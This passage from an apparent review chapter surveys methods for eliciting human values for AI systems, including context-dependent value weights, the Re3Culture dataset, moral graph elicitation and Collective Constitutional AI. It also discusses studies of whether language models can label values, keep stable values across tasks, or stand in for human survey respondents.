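The methods so far give each person one set of weights for one decision. A system that works in several contexts may need several sets. Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt (2025), in *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems*, propose a model that calculates an option's score by multiplying its effect on each value by the weight the person gives that value in that context, and then adding up the results:

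score = weight of value 1 in this context × effect on value 1 + weight of value 2 in this context × effect on value 2 + …

The weights in each context add up to 1. One of their examples is a traveller choosing a route for a business trip or a leisure trip. She might give efficiency 0.8 and ecology 0.2 for the business trip, but efficiency 0.3 and ecology 0.7 for the leisure trip.

| Route | Effect on efficiency | Effect on ecology | Score on business | Score on holiday |
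|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.41 |
| Country road | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.68 |

The model recommends the motorway for business and the country road for the holiday. A system that averaged her weights (0.55 and 0.45) would score the motorway at 0.585 and the country road at 0.580, so it would recommend the motorway for both trips by a negligible margin.

To learn the weights, the system needs examples of which option each person preferred in which context, and expert judgments of which options serve each value better. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues note that an unconstrained model might give someone different weights at 9:00 and 9:01, so they suggest limiting the number of contexts that can change the weights. This also makes learning easier, because having more contexts leaves fewer examples for each. They had not yet tested the model when they proposed it.

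The model allows the weights to vary, but it assumes society agrees on what each value means. Osman and d'Inverno (2024), in *A Computational Framework for Human Values*, describe a case where that assumption fails. They worked on an app through which people ask their social network for everyday help. A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, so that nobody would keep asking for help without offering any. A community that supported older people rejected this definition because the older people mostly needed help and weren't expected to volunteer. This community took fairness to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers.

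An older man who asks for help ten times and never offers any is unfair by the first definition but not by the second. Putting less weight on fairness would stop the app from penalising him, but the app would also do less to protect overworked volunteers. The app needs a different definition of fairness in each community. Osman and d'Inverno propose storing values as a branching diagram, with the general idea at the top, its local meanings below, and conditions that software can check at the bottom. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues list several problems they still have to solve, including values whose meanings vary by context.

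### What recent experiments have learned from

Other recent work tries to learn both the meanings of values and their weights, but does not yet account for context. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (2025) represents each person by a set of positive weights that add up to 1, and combines these with a measure of how well each option serves each value. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this kind of model to whole sequences of actions, which suits a system that has to plan ahead.

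*Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for learning value systems from demonstrations of behaviour and comparisons between courses of action. It tests the method on two simulations, one of firefighters and one of drivers choosing routes on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. The firefighter simulation makes it hard to learn what the values mean. The driver simulation is difficult because the values tend to go together. If the quickest road is usually also the safest, a driver who takes it may care about speed or safety.

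In a simulation, researchers can give the drivers known weights and check whether the method recovers them. They can't do this with real people, whose true weights are unknown.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues used real people's answers, but they combined weights that others had already estimated. Any error in reading Femke's explanation would carry over into her group's agreement.

### Can a model recognise values in a new context?

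Estimating values from written reasons requires someone to label the reasons, and a town may not want to pay annotators to read thousands of them. A classifier trained on one consultation would save money if it also worked on the next.

In *Cross-Domain Classification of Moral Values* (2022), Liscio, Dondera and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise moral values in tweets on seven subjects, including the #MeToo movement and Hurricane Sandy. Training on some subjects helped the model with a new one. But training it on the new subject could make it forget part of what it had learned about the old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A team that kept updating one classifier would therefore have to keep testing it on earlier subjects.

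The tweets had labels from a general list, so the same labels applied to every subject. Context-specific lists make transfer harder. A classifier trained on the lockdown lists has no label for landscape preservation, however well it handles Dutch comments. Even a label that both contexts share, such as fairness, may have a different definition in each.

The 2024 study of the energy consultation suggests that labelling for a new list may take only modest effort, because a model can learn the list from fairly few examples. Liscio and colleagues measured the model's accuracy with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of the model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. The model scored 0.64 when trained on all the available explanations, and nearly as high with about 30 per cent of them, or roughly 870. One person could read that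 many in about a day at the two comments a minute that the Axies annotators might read, although careful labelling would take longer. Models trained on an English translation scored 0.65, so the original Dutch worked about as well.

A score of 0.64 means the model made many mistakes, but on average they changed people's rankings only a little. On the 20-point scale, the rankings based on the model's labels differed from those based on the annotators' labels by an average of 1.88, which is less than the difference made by putting one pair of values in the wrong order. Some people's rankings were much further off, so the model is more useful for describing a town's values than for identifying Femke's.

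A team starting now could give a large language model the local definitions and have it label comments without any training examples. The team would still need people to label some comments from the new context to check the model's accuracy, because a model that labels lockdown comments well may still mislabel comments about wind turbines.

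## How is this done for language models?

The developer of a general-purpose language model has to choose which contexts to ask annotators about, whereas a town consulting its residents about energy policy already has one. Users might face countless situations, and the developer will probably miss any value that matters only in the ones left out.

Re3Culture, a 2026 dataset, covers thousands of everyday questions in four Asian cultures. An earlier method, moral graph elicitation, used only three questions, but its participants also judged which values were wiser.

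### Who chose the people and the questions in Re3Culture?

For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected the data in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. To find people with long experience of each culture, they considered several indicators together, including nationality, ethnicity, length of residence, main language, family background and the culture each person identified with. Among those who qualified, they sought a mix of ages, genders and regions (or ethnic groups, in Singapore), but did not try to match each population exactly. Participants also had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models.

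The paper reports more than 700 participants. Its tables list 924 people who filled in value questionnaires, but the average number of rankings per person implies that only about 504 people ranked values for specific questions, including roughly 100 each in Japan and South Korea.

The questions came from more than 450,000 records, mostly real conversations between people and chatbots, along with some that a model had written. After removing duplicates, the researchers had language models, mainly GPT-5.2, filter the questions in four steps:

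1. **Does the answer depend on values?** Factual questions dropped out, and so did requests from users who had already decided what to do and only wanted help with the wording.
2. **Do people really face this situation?** GPT-5.2 searched the web for similar problems and scored each question from 1 to 5. Those below 3 dropped out.
3. **Would cultures answer differently?** Several models answered each question, both normally and in the role of someone from a particular culture. A question stayed only if the answers reflected different priorities and the target culture's answers stood out from the others.
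4. **Do existing theories recognise the values involved?** A question stayed if it engaged values from general frameworks such as Schwartz's, and if ranking those values differently could change the answer.

The filter saved participants a lot of reading, but it relied on models to select the situations that reveal a culture's values. In a test on 100 questions that people had already sorted, the first step wrongly discarded 12 of the 55 that depended on values. The third step could do more damage because it relies on models' ability to imitate each culture. If Korean families often argue about something the models have learned little about, the imitations may all give the same bland answer, and no Korean participant will see the question. The fourth step relies on the theories' universal lists of values, so a question about a value they don't cover is likely to fail.

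Participants could reject questions that had passed the filter but couldn't restore ones it had removed. Each person chose one of 15 topics, such as family or work, then a subtopic and a question. They rated from 1 to 5 how important the values involved were in their culture, how far their culture's judgment would differ from others', and how likely the situation was in real life. If any rating was below 4, they had to pick another question. Selecting questions this way makes sense for comparing cultures, but it leaves out important situations that most cultures judge similarly, so the dataset probably makes the four cultures look more different than they are.

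### How participants ranked their values

For each question, participants picked the relevant values from a menu of about 12, added any that were missing, and ranked them. They then wrote an answer that followed the ranking and listed responses to avoid. They did all this twice, first for what their community would expect and then for themselves. One Singaporean ranked these values for the question of whether a person should stay in the background and not seek the spotlight:

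| Rank | What the community would put first | What the participant put first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Showing modesty and restraint in public | Rewarding demonstrated competence and achievement |
| 2 | Rewarding demonstrated competence and achievement | Pursuing personal growth and development |
| 3 | Maintaining social harmony and stability | Being genuine rather than performing |

An assistant that learned only from the community's column would give this person advice they disagree with. If it learned only from the personal column, it couldn't warn them how others might react.

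Language models also supplied the values on the menus. Yao and colleagues took about 544,000 value statements that models had produced while answering the candidate questions, grouped them into 396 values, and built each question's menu from the values models had raised for it. This is closer to filtering a universal list than to Axies, where the annotators name the values themselves. Participants could add a value, but ticking a listed one takes less effort.

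Reviewers sent back work that broke the rules, and two of the rules affect whose values the dataset contains. Reviewers rejected a description of the community's values if it represented "only a very small minority viewpoint". They also objected if a participant's personal and community answers were very similar in more than 80 per cent of cases. This second rule catches people who paste the same answer twice, but it also pushes people who do share their community's values to invent a difference.

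The resulting dataset has 6,402 pairs of rankings covering 4,219 distinct questions. That averages about one and a half people per question, which is too few to show a community's view of any single question, but the data can describe its priorities on a topic such as family.

### What the rankings show

Comparing groups' answers to the same questionnaire can show whether it matters who takes part. Yao and colleagues used a short Schwartz questionnaire, scored each answer from 0 to 5, and adjusted for each person's average so that only their priorities counted. The average gap per value was 0.354 between cultures and 0.306 between demographic groups within a culture, so age groups or regions within one country can differ almost as much as countries do.

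Random subsets of a community also came closer to the full sample than single demographic groups did. Some of that difference may be chance, because averages for small groups are less reliable, and some demographic groups may have been smaller than the smallest random subsets, which contained a fifth of the respondents. Even so, a developer who recruits only young city-dwellers shouldn't assume that they represent their country.

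The same questionnaire was a poor guide to what people put first in a particular situation. The researchers had a model match each value on the menus to one of Schwartz's ten. If someone chose values that matched security and self-direction and ranked the security one first, for example, the researchers checked whether that person's questionnaire score was also higher for security. The questionnaire predicted the order correctly about 53 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50 per cent.

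Any mistakes in the matching would push this figure towards 50 per cent. The test also covered only the order of the values a person had picked, and a questionnaire might better predict which values they pick. Still, 53 per cent counts against methods such as Poole and Jahanbakhsh's, which use a person's questionnaire scores to choose between the values relevant to a question.

Priorities also differed by topic. In questions about law, rights and social justice, participants gave conformity more emphasis than self-direction (0.20 and 0.15, as shares of the total). In questions about personal life choices, the shares were 0.36 for self-direction and 0.12 for conformity. These comparisons come closer than the earlier psychological studies to showing that people's priorities shift between contexts. But as with the nursing-home resident's privacy, what is at stake may differ between topics while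 people's weights stay the same. Participants also had to choose a new subtopic each time, so nobody ranked the same question twice, and some of the variation may come from unstable answers.

Yao and colleagues analyzed the PRISM dataset to find out how much the preferences used in RLHF reveal about people's values. PRISM's participants had explained in their own words why they preferred some replies to others. A model categorized the explanations from 775 conversations about values or controversial subjects, and could give each one several labels.

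| Reason for preferring a reply | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| It was helpful | 55.7% |
| It was factual and informative | 29.5% |
| It was well written | 17.4% |
| It gave several viewpoints | 11.7% |
| It agreed with the person's values | 11.4% |

People didn't mention values steadily more often as the replies' values differed more. When the researchers divided pairs of replies into four groups, from the most similar values to the least, people mentioned values 5.7, 15.5, 13.9 and 10.4 per cent of the time. People may not recognise their own reasons, and someone might call a reply helpful because they share the outlook it expresses. A developer who sees only the preferred reply can't tell whether someone chose it for its values or for another reason.

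Written answers can hide the reasons too. Two Singaporeans agreed that neighbours shouldn't pressure each other to set their air conditioning to 25°C during a heatwave. One ranked educating people with facts first and using resources wisely second, while the other ranked freedom of choice first and voluntary participation second. If the city proposed to publish every household's electricity use, the first might welcome the information and the second might object. A model trained only on their shared answer would have no basis for predicting that difference.

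Ranking the values directly gives the model more information, although the ranking often had little visible effect on the answers. A language model judged 95 per cent of answers consistent with the values people had chosen, but only 35 per cent clearly followed the ranking. That 35 per cent fell to 13 per cent when the researchers swapped the top two values, so the order does carry some information. The high consistency is expected, since the instructions required it and reviewers checked for it.

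### How moral graph elicitation works

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, wanted to combine people's values without averaging them. OpenAI funded the first run, according to Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*. The 500 participants were chosen to represent the US population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot: a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or someone asks what weapons the rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021.

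GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its reply. Many people begin with a slogan or a rule, so it asked about choices they had made and what they had paid attention to at the time. Klingefjord and colleagues define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing, provided that the person sees attending to them as part of living well and not just as a means to an end. When you choose a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend, looking for a place quiet enough for an intimate conversation reflects something you value, while checking that it is open is only a practical step.

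This method splits familiar values into several. Klingefjord's (2024) talk about it, *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, described three people who all value honesty. One pays attention to whether a statement feels right as they say it, another to whether listeners might take it too strongly, and the third to whether the evidence supports it. A chatbot could follow any one of these and neglect the other two.

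GPT-4 wrote each value on a card with a title, a summary and the list of things to attend to, and the participant could ask for changes. In the end, 97 per cent of participants had a card. The software merged cards that expressed the same value, which left 85 cards, and 95 per cent of participants felt that the merged version represented them well.

Participants then compared the values. GPT-4 wrote short stories about people who had moved from one value to another in a particular context. Each participant read three and said whether the person in the story had become wiser. If a majority agreed, the software drew an arrow from the old value to the new one. The 85 values and 100 such arrows make up the moral graph. Participants took a median of 15 minutes to complete the whole process.

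A new value counts as wiser than an old one in a context if people who learn to choose by the new value no longer need the old one there, because it either captures what was important about the old one or balances it against other concerns. In the homework case, participants thought that someone who moved from instilling discipline to igniting curiosity had become wiser. Both values aim at a sense of achievement, and participants thought curiosity was a better way to achieve it. But they saw neither curiosity nor a healthy family environment as wiser than the other, since someone who moves between those two has changed aims.

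### Ranking three values

PageRank, which Google's founders developed to rank web pages, ranks the values. It scores each value by the share of time an imaginary visitor would spend there. The visitor starts at a random value. In the standard version, the visitor follows an arrow 85 per cent of the time and otherwise jumps to a random value. From a value with no outgoing arrow, the visitor always jumps at random.

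The homework example has three values and one arrow, from discipline to curiosity. Random jumps give every value the same basic share, *b*. Curiosity also gets 85 per cent of discipline's score, so its total is 1.85*b*. The three scores must add up to 1, so *b* + 1.85*b* + *b* = 1 and *b* is 0.26.

If participants had also approved a move from curiosity to a healthy family environment, the family value would get *b* plus 85 per cent of 1.85*b*, or about 2.57*b*, and *b* would fall to 0.18.

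| Value | Score with one arrow | Score with the invented second arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Instilling discipline | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Igniting curiosity | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| A healthy family environment | 0.26 | 0.47 |

In the second graph, curiosity and the family value each have one arrow pointing to them, so counting arrows would tie them. PageRank ranks the family value first because the value it improves on is also an improvement on another. Klingefjord and colleagues compare this to filling a job by asking everyone to recommend the best person they know, then asking the people recommended to do the same.

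The first graph shows a weakness in the scoring. Curiosity scores almost twice as much as the family value, although participants judged neither wiser than the other. The family value also ties with discipline, which participants judged less wise in its only comparison. A low score can therefore mean that people found a value less wise or that they never compared it with anything. Most pairs are never compared, since 85 values form 3,570 pairs and 100 arrows can connect at most 3 per cent of them. The algorithm ranks values separately for each context, so unrelated values don't need to be compared, but each ranking then rests on even fewer arrows.

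### What the participants thought of it

About 89 per cent of participants felt well represented by the process, and 75 per cent said they had gained respect for the other participants. The researchers also showed people their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89 per cent thought their value had ended up in a fair position. In the appendix, the researchers treat this as proof that people endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. That is a stronger claim, because someone can think the result was fair and still believe their own value should have won.

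Klingefjord and colleagues also hoped that the graph would favour the values of people with relevant experience without anyone having to appoint experts. In the 60 interviews where a participant mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "informed autonomy", named in 22 per cent of them. As the researchers added more participants' judgments, this value rose to first place under PageRank but fell slightly under a simple vote count. This is encouraging, but it is one value in one scenario, and the same people named 19 other values.

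When participants chose values that would suit their scenario, they picked 38.2 per cent of those from the same scenario and 38.3 per cent of those from the other two. The researchers took this as evidence that the values generalise to new situations. But if values from a question about weapons suit a question about homework equally well, the original context may not have mattered much. The software had also selected values similar to the participant's own, which would have made those from other scenarios look more suitable.

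### Does "wiser" bring back a universal standard?

Klingefjord and colleagues say their method doesn't require anyone to accept an ultimate rule such as maximising pleasure. Each comparison applies to one context, and participants only judge whether a particular change was an improvement. The values in the graph also come from participants, not from a fixed list.

But a majority's judgment of wisdom still applies to everyone. One woman began by telling the chatbot that abortion was murder, and the interview produced a card called "Religious Adherence", about helping users follow their religious beliefs. She accepted it only for fellow Christians, because she thought it wrong to encourage a Muslim or a Buddhist in a false religion. The chatbot assured her that the card "wouldn't be used to guide interactions with all users", even though the project was meant to produce a shared target. In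 the final graph, her value lost to "Faith-anchored personal growth", which emphasises a person's own relationship with their faith and their conscience.

Many people would call that progress, but someone who believes that scripture should overrule personal conscience would call it a mistake. The definition of "wiser" favors the first view, because it counts balancing a value against other concerns as a gain, and she believes God's commands shouldn't be balanced against anything. So the method does assume a general standard, though a less demanding one than a universal list of values. It leaves open which values people hold but assumes that they will mostly agree on what counts as learning.

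The study can't fully establish how far people agree, because all its participants were American and GPT-4 wrote each story to make the change look like a plausible gain in wisdom. A persuasive story might win people over whichever direction the change went. One test would be to write a second story for each pair of values with the change reversed, for example from curiosity to discipline, and show it to different participants. If they approved of the reversed change too, the storytelling would explain the votes better than the values do.

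The graph had only one small cycle, in which the arrows lead back to where they started, and the researchers see this lack of contradictions as a good sign. But a cycle can appear only if the software writes stories that point in conflicting directions. The researchers also left out about 4 per cent of conflicts because they found no value that would balance the two sides. In those cases the model would have to decide for itself, perhaps on the questions where people most want a say.

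### Asking the public for general principles

A simpler approach is to ask people for rules that apply everywhere. In 2023, Anthropic published Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 US adults proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. They used Polis, a website for finding statements that have support across groups that otherwise disagree. Anthropic turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, a short list of principles, and trained a model to follow it. During training, a language model compares possible replies and picks the one that better fits a principle, so people don't have to judge each reply.

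Klingefjord and colleagues object that many of the statements are too vague to guide a model. Those with broad support included "The AI should always do the right thing", "The AI should be fun" and "The AI should not give advice". Two people could support the first and disagree about every difficult case. The last is clear enough, but a model that followed it would not help the parent with the homework problem.

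Two exercises on Polis, each with 300 Americans, provided a comparison with the moral graph study. One was about general rules for a chatbot and the other was about the abortion question. Participants in the moral graph study gave higher ratings on every question about how legitimate the process seemed. Some of that difference may come from the format. People will probably feel better represented after a chatbot spends 15 minutes asking about their lives and sums up what they care about than after reading a page of strangers' statements, even if their answers have no more influence.

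General principles have two advantages. They cover situations that nobody thought to ask about, and people write and vote on them without a language model in between. In the moral graph study, GPT-4 conducted the interviews, wrote the cards and made up the stories. In Re3Culture, models filtered the questions and drafted the menus. Both studies relied heavily on language models to get detailed values from hundreds of people, and the models' own priorities could have entered at each step.

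The projects also differ in how the answers were used. Anthropic trained a model based on the answers it collected. Klingefjord and colleagues planned to train a model on a larger graph but had not finished when they published, so they didn't know whether users would prefer it. Re3Culture provides data for other developers. A company that hasn't committed in advance to following any of these results can ignore them, in which case the participants have, in Coyne's terms, supplied evidence without exercising authority.

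### Do models keep the same values across contexts?

Eliciting people's values for a context is only useful if a developer can check whether the model acts on them there. In *ValueCompass*, Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in healthcare, education, collaborative writing and public services. They asked five language models and 112 people in seven countries how much they agreed with each of 56 values from Schwartz's research. DeepSeek-R1 matched people's answers best, with an average F1 score of 0.529. All five models matched people in India least well.

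F1 normally measures success at finding the items coded as 1, and the researchers coded disagreement with a value as 1 and agreement as 0, so that score doesn't mean the model agreed with people on about half the values. Suppose people reject 10 of the 56 values, and a model rejects those 10 and 10 others. They agree on 46 values, or 82 per cent, but the F1 score is only 0.67. The study also had only four people for each combination of country and setting. Shen and colleagues conclude that values shift between settings, but their main results compare countries.

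In their comments, many participants said that values such as ambition, wealth and enjoying life were irrelevant to AI. When they described their own priorities for AI, they mentioned fairness most often, followed by trustworthiness, accuracy and transparency. Accuracy and transparency aren't on Schwartz's list, which describes what people want from their own lives. The moral graph interviews have a similar problem because they draw on choices the interviewees made themselves. For example, when someone is considering an abortion, a chatbot may need to attend to different things than a good friend would.

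*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn et al., 2026) tested whether a model's apparent values stay the same when its task changes. Earlier studies had found them stable when researchers reworded a question or reordered the options. This study kept the question the same and changed what the model was writing: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a video blog script, or nothing in particular. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices between two options.

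Some of the choices were between two countries, such as which has "cooler people" or is more democratic. For each model and question, the researchers compared every pair of writing tasks. The task made a statistically significant difference in 37 per cent of the 300 comparisons, when chance would produce about 5 per cent. Even on factual questions, such as which country has a higher life expectancy, answers shifted in 31 per cent of comparisons. The most capable of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was the most sensitive to the task, with 33 significant differences out of 60. The smallest, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, had 15.

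Compared with its own average, every model favoured richer countries more when it wasn't writing anything in particular, and poorer countries more when it was writing a video blog. An auditor who used only bare questions would therefore overestimate each model's usual preference for richer countries.

Other choices involved trade-offs, such as how many lives in one region the model treats as equal to one life in another. The order of outcomes stayed broadly the same across tasks, but the median change in these exchange rates was a factor of 2.47. For example, a model that treated two lives as equal to one in a news article might treat about five as equal to one in a school essay.

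The models may only have been imitating a genre. A video blogger may well praise different countries from a newspaper, and a model that writes a convincing script hasn't necessarily changed its values. This is a good reason not to treat each script as a sincere statement. But users receive the script whether or not it is sincere, and the same doubt applies to answers to the bare question, since answering a quiz is also a task.

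Developers can't infer much about a model's values in one context from a test it passed in another. A shift between contexts isn't always a fault, though, because people also want different priorities in different situations. As with Ruth's answers, developers can tell context-specific values from framing effects by asking whether people would accept the change in the situation as a good reason for a different answer. Participants in Re3Culture gave self-direction more weight in personal choices than in legal questions, so a model that did the same would be following them. But few people would accept a school essay as a reason to value a life less.

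Developers can't check every context. Re3Culture's categories include 146 subtopics and 17 kinds of task, such as giving advice or settling a conflict, which makes 9,928 combinations across the four cultures, too many for its 6,402 pairs of rankings to cover. A developer could instead take a few hundred of its questions and vary the format or the topic. Changing only the format, from a chat to an essay or a news article, should leave the model's priorities mostly unchanged. Changing the topic should shift them roughly as it shifted the participants' priorities.

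## Can language models replace the human annotators?

A language model could identify the values in what residents wrote, as the Axies annotators did, or it could answer in the residents' place. Models already do parts of the first job about as well as people. The evidence that they can do the second is weaker, and the main objection to using them that way would remain even if models improved.

### Labelling comments with a ready-made list

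The simplest reading task is to apply a list that someone else has drawn up. *EAVIT* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) combines two models to label arguments with 20 values based on Schwartz's. A small model reads each text five times. It accepts the values it finds in most readings, drops those it rarely finds, and passes the doubtful ones, about three per text, to OpenAI's GPT-4o with their definitions. The combination scored an F1 of 0.69 on a public test set, compared with 0.52 to 0.58 for GPT-4o alone, and GPT-4o processed at most a fifth as much text as it did alone. But the small model was trained on about 5,400 arguments that people had labelled, and a town with a new list has no such labels.

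Disagreement between annotators limits how well any model can score. For *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), twelve annotators labelled 1,000 short Russian texts, with two annotators per text each picking the one Schwartz value it expressed most clearly. The two picked the same value for 62.4 per cent of the texts (a kappa of 0.58). On the other 37.6 per cent, a model can match at most one of them, so it could agree with individual annotators at most 81.2 per cent of the time (62.4 plus half of 37.6).

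Twenty models averaged 68.3 per cent on these texts, and the best, Google's Gemma 4 26B, reached 85.9. It could exceed 81.2 because Chetvergov and colleagues scored the models against labels from two other models, not against the annotators' labels. Those two models had labelled 43,165 existing texts and agreed on about a third, from which the researchers took the 1,000. The annotators matched these labels 78.1 per cent of the time, less often than Gemma did, but that may only mean that models tend to label texts alike. Choosing texts on which the two models agreed also favours clear ones, so scores on a town's ordinary comments would probably be lower.

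The models wrongly labelled 29.5 per cent of the universalism texts as benevolence but made the reverse mistake only 2.9 per cent of the time, so they tended to treat concern for everyone as kindness to people nearby. This could have affected comments in the lockdown corpus about solidarity between regions. Definitions might help, since the models were given only the names of the values while the annotators had a guide.

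Readers agree even less when they can assign several values to one text. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 Americans rate how strongly posts on X expressed each of Schwartz's 19 values. The table shows how closely one person's ranking of a post's values matched other rankings of the same post.

| Compared with | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
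| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other people | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on 600 posts that people agreed about | 0.294 |
| The same model, adjusted to the person | 0.334 |

The figures are low partly because most posts express few of the 19 values, so a small change in one rating can reorder the whole ranking. The trained model beat another person for much the same reason the average did. It predicts a typical rating and leaves out individual quirks. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) found the same with a different model on these posts. That model's typical error against the consensus was 1.45, compared with 1.74 for an individual annotator.

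Some of the annotators' quirks came from their own values. For eight of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly people held the value helped predict whether they saw it in a post. The adjusted model accounted for such differences by using each person's answers to 25 extra questions. The influence of people's own values is also a reason to worry about a value list drawn up by three similar people.

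Newer models do better without special training. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) repeated 14 labelling tasks from political science with 13 models and the paper's three authors, all doctoral students. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most with each other, their agreement averaged 0.61 on a measure similar to kappa, and every model except the oldest had an agreement with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the students' agreement fell to 0.28, and the models' agreement with them was between 0.29 and 0.44. Paid crowd workers, like those who labelled comments in the Axies study, agreed with the students less than the models did.

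The students had no joint training, so an experienced team would probably set a higher standard. Much of the disagreement came from the instructions. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one vague set, the students' agreement rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and that of most recent models also rose. A town should therefore clarify a value such as "distrust", whose name doesn't convey its definition, before it blames its readers.

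Specialist material may be harder for language models. *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 121 features of rituals and found that they performed worse than people even on features that people reliably agreed about.

### From labels to counts

A model that labels single comments fairly well can still mislead a council about how much each group cares about an issue. Suppose 30 per cent of villagers' comments and 10 per cent of townspeople's comments express landscape preservation. Suppose also that a classifier finds half of these comments and wrongly adds the label to 5 per cent of the others. It will label 15 + 3.5 = 18.5 per cent of the villagers' comments and 5 + 4.5 = 9.5 per cent of the townspeople's, which shrinks a 20-point difference to 9 points.

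Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Measuring Human Values in Text With Classifiers*, found that models miscounted mentions of values in news articles and party manifestos that experts had labelled with Schwartz's 19 values. Their classifier found 39 per cent too few mentions with its default setting and 28 per cent too many with the setting that gave the best F1 score. Gemma 2 9B, a small, older language model, missed the total by 54 to 86 per cent, depending on how they used it. Larger models may count more accurately, but a good F1 score would not prove that they do.

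### From thousands of texts to a list

Axies annotators also have to decide what the values are. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave most of this work to GPT-4o. They used 5,728 posts, each about a choice between two options, from four advice forums on Reddit.

1. GPT-4o reads a post, along with the costs and benefits of each option, and names the main value behind each option in one to four words. For someone torn between moving to a city and staying in a small town, it named "fulfillment" and "stability".
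2. The researchers collect the different names, 2,288 in all.
3. Software turns each name into a vector, as in Axies, and groups names whose vectors are close together.
4. GPT-4o gives each group a name that covers its members.
5. The software then groups the groups. This produced 175 values, then 33, and finally four.

The researchers merged groups with similar names and rewrote unclear ones. They also chose in advance to end with four.

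In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic had Claude read 308,210 conversations between users and Claude. Claude named 2,483 values that users had stated and 3,307 that its own replies expressed. At two conversations a minute, a person would need more than 2,500 hours to read them all. By comparison, a group of three Axies annotators read about 400 comments and spent roughly nine combined hours on reading and merging.

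A model could read all 59,461 lockdown comments, so finding a rare value would no longer depend on which comments the software showed each annotator. The gain is smaller for a town's consultation, which people can label in full. Four people labelled all 3,229 explanations in the energy consultation dataset that Liscio and colleagues used in 2024.

Reading more doesn't settle how detailed the list of values should be. A council can't ask residents to weigh 2,288 values, but four are too vague to decide where a wind turbine should go. The useful distinctions are at the levels in between, but merging values can remove them. For example, Huang and colleagues found separate values for "patient autonomy", "team autonomy" and "learner autonomy", which a higher level of the list might combine. A person or a language model could likewise merge solidarity into fairness.

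The final four values in Chen and colleagues' list were exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection. They correspond almost one to one to Schwartz's four larger groups. This may be because Schwartz's structure appears in everyday dilemmas, or because GPT-4o was trained on a great deal of text about Schwartz. This method can't distinguish between the two explanations.

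Both teams had people check the model's work. In Chen and colleagues' study, two authors accepted 92 per cent of 800 value names, and reviewers approved 98.8 per cent of the values in a sample from Huang and colleagues. However, accepting a suggested value is easier than naming one unaided. Two reviewers might accept "stability" for the person who stays in the small town, when the writer was thinking of an ageing mother. Asking people to name the value before they see the model's answer, or asking the writer, would be a stricter check.

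Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, automated the whole process, including measuring how strongly each value appears. They argue that the method can build a list of values for any context from texts written there. But they wanted to describe the values of models, so they demonstrated it on model-written texts. The results don't show how well it would handle residents' comments.

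### Can a model stand in for the people?

A ministry could also skip the consultation and ask a model to answer as different people, such as a 70-year-old widow in Groningen or a café owner in Utrecht. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) traces this idea of "silicon samples" to Lisa Argyle and colleagues, who in 2023 reproduced overall patterns in US political surveys by giving a model demographic descriptions.

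Later comparisons were less encouraging. According to *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), several studies found that simulated answers vary less than people's, and some found that the simulated answers match those of older people and disadvantaged groups less closely. Simulated answers also tend to resemble what outsiders expect a group's members to say more than what the members actually say.

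Yao and colleagues found the same weaknesses when they compared simulations with the participants in Re3Culture. The simulated members of each culture differed less from one another than the real ones did. The simulations usually matched adults aged 18 to 44 better than older people, and in Singapore they matched the Chinese, Malay and Indian communities better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. They also came closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants themselves valued.

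Losing variety in the answers matters more for finding values than for polling. Suppose 2 per cent of nursing-home residents care most about deciding who enters their room. Among 1,000 real residents, about 20 would have a reason to mention it. If 1,000 simulated residents all gave the most likely answer, none would mention it, but the averages a poll measures would hardly change.

*Are We Aligned?* (Yamani, Baslyman and Ahmed, 2025) compared models with two groups from an earlier survey: 140 AI practitioners and a sample matched to the US population. When asked for the five most important of 12 values for AI, the eight most consistent models together chose the same five as the practitioners, including fairness. The public chose performance instead of fairness.

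The models then rated seven values in medicine, banking, marketing and streaming. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.70 with the public's and 0.68 with the practitioners', which doesn't support Yamani and colleagues' conclusion that the models were closer to the practitioners here too. Like people, the models rated the values as most important in medicine and least important in streaming, so they capture some of the effect of context. They were less consistent in practice, favouring fairness and privacy over performance in direct trade-offs but ranking performance first or second among software requirements in three of the four contexts. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

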